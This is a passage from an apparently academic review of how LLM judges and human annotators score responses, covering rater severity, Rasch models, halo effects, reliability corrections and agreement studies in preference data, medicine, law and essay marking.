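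A source that is equally strict on everything has lower intercepts but the same loadings. This breaks full invariance, because a 3 from one source does not mean the same as a 3 from the other. It still satisfies metric invariance, a weaker form that only requires equal loadings.

Unequal loadings are more worrying because the same total score can then mean different things. For example, a rubric might measure helpfulness with separate questions on accuracy, completeness and kindness. Experts' overall idea of helpfulness might show up mostly in their accuracy scores, and the crowd's mostly in its kindness scores. Sühr and colleagues conclude that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups.

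A related check is for differential item functioning, where a question works differently for two groups at the same level of the construct. A mathematics problem about cricket, for instance, may be harder for pupils who don't know the game than for others who are equally good at mathematics. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies the idea to people rating hate speech. In its model, each rater has an overall severity, and an extra term lets that severity vary by question. The paper uses similar terms to check whether severity also varies with the group that a comment targets.

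If a judge rates the helpfulness of every response half a point lower than the crowd does, the difference is easy to adjust for. But if it is as strict as the crowd on coding answers and two points stricter on answers that offer comfort, the difference needs more explanation. The judge may give comfort little weight in helpfulness, or it may be bad at recognising good comfort.

The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity separately from quality. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used it for ratings of summaries:

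log[P(c+1) / P(c)] = quality − rater severity − dimension difficulty − threshold

P(c) is the probability that a rater gives score c, and P(c+1) is the probability of the next score up. Each response has a quality, and each rater has a severity. Dimension difficulty accounts for high scores being harder to get on one dimension, such as coherence, than on another. The threshold is the difficulty of the step from c to c+1.

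Take two responses with qualities of 1.5 and 0.5, a dimension difficulty of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.3. For a lenient rater with severity 0 and a strict one with severity 1, the right-hand side of the equation is:

| Response | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Quality 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

A value of 1.0 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher score, 0 means even odds, and −1.0 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 against. The strict rater's values are lower for both responses, but the better response leads by 1.0 with both raters. Severity shifts the scores without changing which response ranks higher. In practice, it can hide some differences at the end of a scale, because a strict rater may give 0 to responses that a lenient rater would split between 0 and 1.

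In the earlier tenant example, one annotator scored the two answers 4 and 1, and the other scored them 1 and 4. Both average 2.5, so neither is stricter, and adjusting for severity wouldn't reconcile their scores. The Rasch model gives each answer only one quality value, so it can't fit both annotators well. Sachdeva and Boudol follow the Rasch tradition, in which a poor fit is evidence about the raters, the questions or the construct. Some statisticians would instead make the model more flexible.

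If analysts fit the model to both sources at once, the quality values will be a compromise that may hide a disagreement. Cong and colleagues instead fitted it separately to human and LLM ratings, then correlated the two sets of quality values. In one analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from human ratings, then estimated how severe LLMs were on that scale. This measures severity well, but it assumes that the human scale suits the LLMs.

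### Three readings of disagreement

Once strictness is accounted for, the remaining disagreement could be random error, a legitimate difference in values or a difference in constructs.

Error certainly happens. Annotators misread instructions, click the wrong button and get tired, and better training and clearer guidelines reduce these mistakes.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers too readily treat disagreement as error. Annotators may reasonably differ in how much they value accuracy, brevity or empathy, and averaging their labels hides this. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than 25% of those cases purely to annotation error. This is evidence against error as the main explanation, but the remaining disagreement may not reflect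 different values, because annotators may also have understood the question differently.

The third possibility is that the raters are answering different questions. For example, one might take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean supportive. They might agree completely if both were asked how informative the response is.

These readings predict different patterns:

| Reading | When the same rater scores again | Where raters differ | When more ratings are averaged | When all raters get the same precise definition |
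|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Scores change | Anywhere, with no pattern | The sources converge | Lapses of attention continue |
| Different values | Scores mostly repeat | Where a response gains one merit at the expense of another | The sources converge if their raters have a similar mix of values | Raters still disagree |
| Different constructs | Scores mostly repeat | Where the two qualities come apart | The sources stay apart | Disagreement shrinks |

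Repeated ratings can expose random error, but they can't show whether raters have different values or are measuring different constructs. Testing that requires changing the instructions or asking narrower questions. If two raters agree that one answer is more accurate and the other warmer but still prefer different answers, they probably differ in values. The boundary isn't always sharp, because someone who values warmth may believe that warmth is part of what "helpful" means. Campbell and Fiske accepted a similar ambiguity in psychology, where a habit of responding that one researcher wanted to exclude could be the trait another wanted to measure.

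Two other possibilities complicate the table. A rater can judge the intended quality and still be consistently wrong, like the annotator without medical training who twice rejected the true claim about vitamin D. A reliable reference should help that annotator, but it would do little to change someone's values. Some questions also allow several correct ratings, so raters who understand them the same way may still give different scores.

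The correction for unreliability also depends on whether differences between workers are treated as error or as different constructs. Suppose half of a crowd scores only accuracy and half scores only warmth, all without error, and the two qualities are unrelated in the sample. If a randomly chosen worker scores each response, the scores will correlate 0.5 with those from another random draw of workers, and 0.5 with those of a judge that measures accuracy perfectly. An analyst who treats differences between workers as error would use 0.5 as the crowd's reliability and get a corrected correlation of 0.71. This is the correlation between the judge's scores and the average of a very large crowd, an average opinion that no individual worker holds. An analyst who counts only inconsistency within each worker's own scores as error would use a reliability of 1, because those scores repeat perfectly,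 and leave the correlation at 0.5.

### Why both sources must score the same responses

All these comparisons need responses that both sources have scored. HelpSteer's annotators and UltraFeedback's GPT-4 judge scored different answers to different prompts, so there are no pairs of scores to correlate. Comparing the two datasets' average scores wouldn't help much, because a higher average could mean better responses, a more lenient source or a different idea of helpfulness. These differences could also cancel out and leave the averages equal.

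Checking each source's reliability separately isn't enough either. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analysed the SummEval dataset, in which three experts and five crowdworkers scored the same 1,600 summaries. Both groups' average coherence scores were reliable (0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers), but the two averages correlated at only 0.04, or about 0.05 after correcting for unreliability.

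The estimate of the experts' reliability may be too high, because they could see each other's earlier scores in a second round of rating. Their errors were therefore not independent, although the correction assumes they were. But this can't explain the result, since even an expert reliability of 0.20 would raise the corrected correlation only to about 0.10. Narayanan also audited 13 resources for validating LLM judges and found that few include separate scores from two identifiable groups of raters for the same items.

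The shared responses need to vary in quality. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range lowers both reliabilities and correlations, so two sources could look unrelated only because nearly all the responses were good. The sample also needs responses that would score differently depending on which construct is being measured, such as the accurate, cold answer to the tenant and the warm, vague one.

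### Why consistent reruns don't make an LLM judge valid

Developers can easily run an LLM judge several times on the same response, and it will often give the same score. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ones. Running the same model again with the same prompt is about as similar as two measurements can be, so matching scores are evidence of reliability only in a narrow sense. They don't show that the judge measures helpfulness, since a program that scored helpfulness by counting words would also give the same score every time.

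The reruns may not even be independent. Cong and colleagues set their judges to choose the most probable next word at every step, which removes the randomness from the output. They note that changing the random seed therefore doesn't produce an independent second rating. A more demanding test would vary something that shouldn't affect the rating, such as the order of the rubric's questions, as Sachdeva and Boudol did.

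*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small LLM judges with nine people on 300 responses from GPT-2, an early language model. Each judge scored every response three times from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. The correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen.

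The people's average had a reliability of 0.996, so correcting for random error would barely change these correlations. Leniency doesn't explain them either, because the judges scored about 23 and 10 points higher than the people on average, and a constant difference doesn't change a correlation. The judges may have measured something different from what the people measured, or they may have measured the same thing badly. Their near-identical reruns fit both explanations equally well.

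## Studies in which different raters score the same responses

People repeat their own scores much less exactly than the LLM judges in Tiwari's study did, which limits how closely any other rater can match a person's scores.

### How far people agree with themselves

Few datasets have the same person rate the same response twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored models' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. They searched for pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

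By this standard, 19.9% of the 683 rating pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of the 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure overestimates inconsistency because 392 of its pairs involved prompts that actually differed in harm. In the other 281, where only the wording differed, the annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. However, the 281 rating pairs come from only three pairs of prompts, so one oddly worded prompt could change these percentages a lot.

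PRISM also contains identical exchanges that the same annotator scored more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which two of those scores were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The team judged that the annotator had no real preference to report in 25 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive another. These cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the team picked them for being inconsistent.

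Inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms also gave lower harm ratings, by 13.2 points on average. Their errors therefore didn't cancel out, which explains why removing these annotators flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale itself, because an annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent and so will look both strict and reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

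Raters may take "helpful" to mean informative or supportive, and Ghafouri and colleagues raise a third possibility, actionable. Neither dataset includes a test of which meaning raters use. Consistency checks would miss these differences in meaning, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or testing for differential item functioning.

### Predicting one person's choice from another's scores

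Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe MultiPref as a dataset of 10,461 response comparisons by 227 annotators, with two crowdworkers and two domain experts for each comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that the four worked independently and judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested whether one rater's scores could replace another's. They predicted that a rater would choose the response that was at least as good as the other on all three qualities and better on at least one. If each response was better on at least one quality, they made no prediction. They applied this rule first to the rater's own three scores and then to the average scores of the other three raters.

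Both versions made a prediction for 2,707 comparisons in which the rater had an overall favourite. Predictions from the rater's own scores were wrong 16 times (0.6%), and those from the other raters' scores were wrong 780 times (28.8%). The rater's own scores were more accurate for 73 of the 80 raters and equally accurate for the other seven. Averaging the other raters' scores didn't cause the gap. When Pan and colleagues used one other rater's scores instead of three raters' scores, the error rate on 2,175 comparisons was still 29.4 percentage points higher than with the rater's own scores.

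Even if all raters mean the same thing by "helpful", a rater's own scores have two advantages over other raters' scores in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that raters mean different things by the word in over a quarter of cases. A rater makes all four judgments in one sitting, so a halo effect may pull the three separate scores into line with the overall choice. A careless reading of one response will also affect both the overall choice and the separate scores, so the scores will still predict the choice even though the judgment was wrong.

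An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose all raters have the same idea of quality, each picks the better response 82% of the time, and each then fills in the other scores to match. A rater's own scores will predict the overall choice perfectly. Another rater's scores will predict it wrongly whenever exactly one of the two has made a mistake:

2 × 0.82 × 0.18 = 29.5%

This is about the size of the gap that Pan and colleagues found, and it arises without any difference in constructs. Suppose instead that raters never make mistakes, but half judge accuracy and half judge warmth, and these favour different responses half the time. Two randomly chosen raters will judge different qualities half the time, and in half of those cases they will disagree. One rater's scores will therefore mispredict the other's choice in 25% of cases, entirely because of the different constructs.

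Repeat ratings could help distinguish between these explanations. Raters would score the three qualities again some weeks later, and researchers would then test how well the new scores predict the raters' original overall choices. An error rate near 29% would point to halo and inconsistency, while one near 0.6% would mean that other raters judge differently, because of either their values or their understanding of the question. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates an output twice.

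Whatever the cause, swapping one person's scores for another's often reversed the predicted winner, even when the scores clearly favored one side, so the result still matters to developers who combine scores from different people. It doesn't show that crowdworkers differ from experts, because the other three raters always included both.

The same paper, which also introduces a test of LLM judges called TradeoffBench, compares people with LLMs on a small sample. On 23 MultiPref comparisons, all four people agreed that each response was better on a different quality. Pan and colleagues had LLM judges score the three qualities for these comparisons, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored one response as better with no trade-off in 16 of 45 valid outputs, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so in 25 of 29. Since the people were unanimous, random human error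 is less likely to explain these differences, though 23 comparisons are few.

### What people disagreed about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Xu, Santosh and Plank cite on disagreement, gives a fuller account of why annotators disagree. It uses the individual annotations from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

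The HelpSteer2 figure is much lower than the 0.706 that the dataset's makers reported for helpfulness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues included the annotations that the makers had removed for high disagreement. They also compared the differences between two responses' scores, and each difference contains the errors in both scores.

They then read a sample of the disputed pairs and listed the likely causes, allowing several for each pair.

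| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |

The researchers inferred these causes from the responses and didn't ask the annotators. They agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa of about 0.6. The list also can't distinguish annotators who had different values from annotators who measured different constructs. HelpSteer2's annotators rated verbosity on a separate scale, but length was still the most common reason their helpfulness scores diverged.

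### Crowdworkers and confident mistakes

Crowdworkers given a clear definition may still not measure what it describes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error. One question was whether the response was factually incorrect, regardless of what the request said. Crowdworkers agreed most about refusals, which anyone can recognize (0.94 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance agreement), and least about factual errors, which take work to check (0.64).

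The team then gave models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the responses, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in the assertive responses. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious responses. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

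The crowd's factuality label therefore partly reflected how confident a response sounded. This is probably a bias in judging facts, because the definition gave crowdworkers little reason to count tone as part of factuality. The researchers had designed the instructions and expected the effect, and they acknowledge that their annotations weren't strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' behaviour supports the researchers' judgment. When Hosking and colleagues paired a response with the wrong prompt, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, although its facts hadn't changed. A bad overall impression seems to have affected how they judged the facts.

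Careless reading can also make a crowd look worse. The crowdworkers in that study rated the mismatched responses lower over 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. On a task with longer texts, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check meant to be easy, while two LLMs, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed it. Disagreement between a crowd like that and an LLM judge would be very weak evidence about whether they were measuring different things.

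### Laypeople, clinicians and LLM judges on emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared how laypeople, experts and LLM judges rated the same responses. An OpenAI model answered 30 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, once with no special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. About three of the study's 94 US adults rated each of the 90 responses, and two LLM judges, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, rated all of them. Two annotators from a professional counselling programme independently rated 60 of the responses.

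All of them rated three broad behaviours. "Soothing" means giving comfort and reassurance, "reframing" means offering another way to see the situation, and "endorsing" means agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who was to blame. The table gives agreement as weighted kappa, except for pairs of laypeople, where it gives an intraclass correlation, a similar measure.

| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
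|---|---|---|---|
| The two LLM judges | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Experts' average and an LLM judge | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Pairs of laypeople | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Laypeople's average and experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Laypeople's average and an LLM judge | 0.40–0.42 | 0.30–0.39 | 0.34–0.40 |

The LLM judges were closer to the experts than the laypeople were on all three behaviours. On endorsing, they matched the experts' average better than the experts matched each other. Chi and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the judges better than experts, because averaging two people's scores removes some of each one's peculiarities. The researchers also chose the 60 responses to cover both high and low levels of endorsing, which tends to raise agreement.

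By majority vote, laypeople noticed 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both experts had marked. Laypeople may have a different idea of endorsing, but their ratings were also very noisy. A rough correction for unreliability raises the agreement between laypeople and experts to about 0.8 for soothing and reframing, and to 1.2 for endorsing, which is impossible for a correlation. This correction treats the agreement figures as correlations and allows for three laypeople and two experts in each average. The estimate is too unstable to prove that the two groups measured the same thing, but random error could account for all of the gap on endorsing and much of the gap on the other two.

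Chi and colleagues asked only the laypeople to rate helpfulness. The laypeople gave the friend and therapist versions almost the same average rating, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. These versions came from a larger set of about 9,000 responses, in which the LLM judges found that the friend versions endorsed more and reframed less. A clinician who thinks that reframing helps people might prefer the therapist versions, in which case the two groups' helpfulness labels would differ, but the study didn't test this.

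### Where people and LLM judges come closest

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people rate 300 responses from 25 models on five traits, and compared their ratings with those of three LLM judges. For individual responses, the correlation between people's and judges' ratings was 0.60 for guardedness (caution and a readiness to refuse) but only 0.14 for deference (keeping to the request and withholding one's own judgment).

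People also agreed with each other much less about deference, so part of the contrast between the two labels comes from noise. The reliability of people's average ratings was 0.43 for guardedness and 0.20 for deference. The judges' agreement with each other was 0.82 for guardedness and 0.31 for deference, which implies that an average of three judges has a reliability of about 0.93 and 0.57. Correcting the correlations between people's and judges' ratings for the unreliability of both gives about 0.95 for guardedness and 0.41 for deference. People and LLM judges therefore seem to have measured almost the same thing when they rated guardedness, but probably not when they rated deference. Contreras chose the 300 responses to cover a wide range of the judges' scores, so agreement might be lower on an ordinary sample.

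The trait closest to helpfulness is what Contreras calls responsiveness, which means adapting to users and engaging with them. The intraclass correlation between people's and judges' ratings of individual responses was 0.42 for responsiveness, 0.51 for guardedness and 0.12 for deference. People's average ratings of responsiveness had a reliability of only 0.18, so 0.42 is about as high as one could expect even if both groups were judging the same quality.

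The verbosity ratings show that noise can look like a difference in constructs. When Contreras averaged the scores for each model, the correlation between verbosity ratings and word count was 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for the people. He takes this as a sign that the judges mostly count words while people consider other things. But the reliability of the people's averages was 0.31, which would limit their correlation with any exact measure to about 0.56. Correcting for this unreliability raises 0.44 to 0.79, so people may rely on length nearly as much as the judges do.

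Judges can also agree closely with people about which response is better overall. *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, compared annotators on 300 samples. Pairs of people agreed nearly 80% of the time, people and LLMs up to 90.3%, and pairs of LLMs more than 90%. But agreement on an overall choice doesn't show that the raters were judging the same quality.

### A stricter threshold or a different idea of relevance

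Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found that people and LLMs each agreed more among themselves than with each other. For 3,969 pairs of a prompt and a fact about a user, such as being a Java developer, three people and five LLMs judged whether the fact should affect the response. Average kappa was 0.426 among the people, 0.597 among the LLMs and 0.300 between the two groups. The people marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the LLMs marked 40% to 60%.

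This looks like a difference in constructs, but a difference in strictness can produce much the same figures. Suppose an LLM marks 50% of the facts, including every one of the 20% that a person marks. The two rank the facts compatibly and differ only in where they draw the line. They agree on 70% of the facts and would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is

(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

This is the highest kappa possible at those rates, and the observed average of 0.300 isn't far below it. The LLMs also marked 82% to 98% of the facts that most of the people had marked, as we'd expect if the LLMs were mainly less strict. The instructions may have encouraged this. Raters were to mark a fact as relevant if it would affect the response in any way, explicitly or implicitly, and the LLMs may have followed that wording more literally than the people did.

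The next stage of the study gives better evidence that the raters were measuring different things. The same people and LLMs compared a generic response with a personalised one. Several open-weight LLM judges gave higher scores to responses that openly mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with the user's interest in machine learning. Such mentions made almost no difference to the people's scores (0.03 points on a five-point scale), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored these responses 0.39 points lower. Leniency can't explain this, because the LLM judges reacted to a particular feature that barely affected the people's scores.

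The human raters weren't very consistent with each other at this stage, with a rank correlation of 0.325. The best LLM judge had a modest correlation with their ratings, about 0.37, but this was no lower than the correlation among the human raters. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that the judge applied a different standard of good personalisation.

### Concrete questions in medicine and law

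Studies in medicine and law suggest that an LLM judge can match experts' ratings on one quality but not on another. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

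Raters agree most on questions about something they can point to in the text. For *When Patients Cut In* (2026), two annotators and an LLM judge read 60 medical dialogues and decided whether the assistant had asked a particular question about eye redness. The annotators agreed on all 60, and the judge matched them on 59, for a kappa of 0.942. A second question, whether the assistant had covered the required advice, required more judgment. The annotators agreed on 55 of the 60 dialogues (kappa 0.831), and their disagreements were mostly over how strictly to apply one requirement. After they resolved these, the judge matched their final labels on 58 (kappa 0.933).

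A much larger comparison also found high agreement. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), eight trained annotators and an LLM judge applied the same checklist to 3,864 items and agreed on 95.4% of them. For English, agreement was 96.5% on factual accuracy and 93.6% on how well the assistant used the context. These are raw percentages, which can make a judge look better than it is when most items have the same answer. If two raters each passed 95% of items at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time. This problem appears in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where physicians often agreed about models that were mostly wrong, but their agreement was less impressive once the researchers corrected for chance. Strong LLM raters in that study still came close to the agreement of an individual physician.

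### Correctness with and without a reference answer

LLM judges tend to do well on correctness when they have an official answer to compare with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to questions about statutes. The human raters were two of the researchers. They had no special legal training, but they also had the official answers and relevant documents, and they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88). The judge was stricter than the people in nearly all the disagreements. Of all the answers, 10.8% were rejected by the judge but accepted by the people, and only 0.9% were the reverse. The judge sometimes rejected an answer that was accurate but left out details, which HelpSteer's correctness rubric also penalises. The judge and the people may therefore have applied different standards of correctness, even with the same official answer.

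*LegalScope* (2026) compared exam questions with real legal cases. On exams with reference answers, the judge's average scores for 28 groups of models correlated at 0.948 with human reviewers' averages. On real cases, scored by two practising Chinese lawyers, the correlation was 0.703, fairly close to the 0.841 between the two lawyers' own averages. On individual answers, the judge's correlation with the lawyers was only 0.312. A judge could therefore rank models well enough but still give poor labels for single answers, and a reward model learns from those labels. The real-case sample had only ten prompts.

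Other results for legal correctness vary just as widely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, lists a study in which an LLM judge's correctness scores correlated with legal experts' at only 0.26 on the study's own data but 0.70 on an existing benchmark. It also lists a set of Chinese legal tasks with detailed scoring criteria from experts, on which the judge reached 0.72 to 0.86, close to the experts' own 0.84 to 0.88. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts and an LLM judge scored responses against specific criteria and agreed on 79.4% of them (kappa 0.589). Detailed criteria may help because they leave raters less to define for themselves, though these studies also differ in their tasks and models.

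### Completeness and suitable caution

Completeness is harder to judge because a rater has to know what is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could separate medical answers that clinicians considered complete from those they considered incomplete. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of all answers.

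*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar failure on human-rights cases. Three LLM judges agreed with each other on comprehensiveness more than three people did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance), but each judge's scores correlated with the people's consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges shared a pattern of their own. That may be true, but the human scores are too unreliable to prove it. If one person's reliability is roughly 0.09, the average of three people's scores has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. The people usually scored within one point of each other, so their low alpha may partly reflect how little the scores varied.

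Human raters also have trouble agreeing on personal relevance. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students in health informatics and an LLM judge rated replies to health misinformation. Their overall quality scores had a rank correlation of 0.72. Agreement was strongest on overall quality and on whether the advice was practical for the user. It was weakest on whether the reply was grounded in the user's own situation, both among the students and between them and the judge.

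LLM judges often give higher scores than experts. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that lawyers were the strictest raters, both on whether a response covered the legal issues and on whether it got them right. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave each of three LLM-written exam papers between 85 and 90 points, more than the official Polish examining committee gave. It was especially generous about the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, and largely overlooked weaknesses that the committee listed. Three papers are too few to estimate how large the gap usually is.

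*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had clinicians and LLM judges rate a quality related to honesty, whether a response shows suitable uncertainty when the information needed for a medical answer is missing. The stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52% of 50 responses, and four LLM judges approved 14 to 32 percentage points more. The gap seemed to depend on the kind of case. The extra approvals were concentrated in cases where the clinical facts didn't settle the answer, which is where expressing uncertainty matters most.

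## Studies of which qualities each rater's scores separate

An LLM judge's correctness scores can match people's fairly well and still measure something broader than correctness. If the judge's style and completeness scores rise and fall with its correctness scores, all three may reflect one general impression.

### Criteria that early LLM judges confused

Hu and colleagues found signs of this in 2024, using models that are now old. They had GPT-3.5 score SummEval's summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency (whether the summary's claims match the source article). With the best prompt, its correlations with expert scores ran from 0.41 for fluency to 0.58 for coherence. But its scores for different criteria correlated with each other much more strongly than the experts' scores did. Its fluency scores also matched the experts' scores for another criterion better than they matched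 the experts' fluency scores, and the same was true of its relevance scores.

Random error may partly explain why the experts' scores for different criteria were less correlated. If their scores for every criterion were as reliable as their coherence scores (0.79), correcting for this error would raise those correlations by about a quarter.

The team then ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They edited 1,000 texts from summarisation, paraphrasing and table-to-text conversion in 18 ways each, with every edit meant to damage one quality. Spelling mistakes lowered GPT-3.5's grammaticality score by 3.65 points on a five-point scale, but also lowered coherence by 1.16 and informativeness by 0.61. Contradicting a fact in the source lowered non-contradiction by 3.68 points and simplicity by 2.54, although the text was no more complicated. Deleting a sentence lowered informativeness by only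 0.11. GPT-4 detected more of the intended damage but was worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge, did worst on both counts.

Hu and colleagues wrote five descriptions of each criterion, from a bare name to a definition of every score, and GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically under all five. It apparently relied on the name, except for unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination", where a full definition helped. Shorter descriptions did make its scores for different criteria more alike. Explicitly telling it to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The wording did affect the 40 human annotators. With detailed definitions, their judgments of what each edit should affect matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

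For judges like these, two datasets with different written definitions of "fluency" could contain nearly the same labels, because the model applied its own standard of fluency in both cases. Comparing the rubrics would then exaggerate the difference between the labels.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a similar pattern in scores for assistant responses. It analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user prompts. It used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce the observed correlations. Correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one dimension, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. The published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style, but only 0.18 between correctness and safety and roughly zero between correctness and conciseness. GPT-4o's scores therefore separated correctness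 from safety and conciseness, but much less from style. Style may have affected its correctness scores, or the correct responses may have been better written.

### Severity, halo and model versions in essay marking

Educational researchers have studied these problems in human examiners for a century. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied their methods to 12 LLM judges and fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays by students preparing for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of the judges also marked 1,400 English essays. Each judge marked each essay at least three times. ENEM essays can get up to 200 points on each of five competencies, or 1,000 in total.

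All 12 judges' totals correlated similarly with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the judges differed in severity. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

Differences in the judges' average severity accounted for 16.7% of the variation in ENEM totals. Another 14.3% came from disagreements about particular essays that persisted when the judges marked the essays again, and 7.8% came from differences between reruns. The 14.3% would include any differences in what the judges were measuring, but also each judge's consistent mistakes. Adjusting each judge's average to match 100 human-scored essays cut the typical error from 191 points to 160, so most of the error did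 not come from average severity.

As in other studies, the judges were more consistent than accurate. Nine of them reached a reliability of 0.80 from a single run, and the other three needed two runs. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge differed from the human scores more than trained people differed from each other.

The halo results are less clear. Sunkavalli used a Rasch model to estimate what each essay should score on each competency, given its overall quality and the judge's severity. He then checked whether a judge who scored an essay higher than expected on one competency also did so on the others. For the LLM judges, the differences between actual and expected scores had an average correlation of 0.26 between competencies. In the planned comparison, the correlations for people marking English essays were near zero on one set and 0.26 on another. This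 suggested that the LLMs had at least as much halo as people.

That comparison used different essays and rubrics. When Sunkavalli had the LLMs score the same English essays as the human raters, using the same categories, the result reversed.

| Essay set | LLM judges (median) | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

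The human figures also rose, from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, only because Sunkavalli had fitted the model to people and LLMs together. A measure that changes this much can't support comparisons between studies, and he treats the question as unresolved. Hu and colleagues' comparison should be read with caution too, because it used simple correlations, which Sunkavalli doesn't accept on their own as evidence of halo.

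He got a firmer result by having six of the cheaper judges score each competency in a separate call. Their median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. The essays were the same, so real links between the competencies can't explain the drop. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also used separate calls as a precaution for its main results, citing research on halo in human ratings that goes back to Thorndike in 1920.

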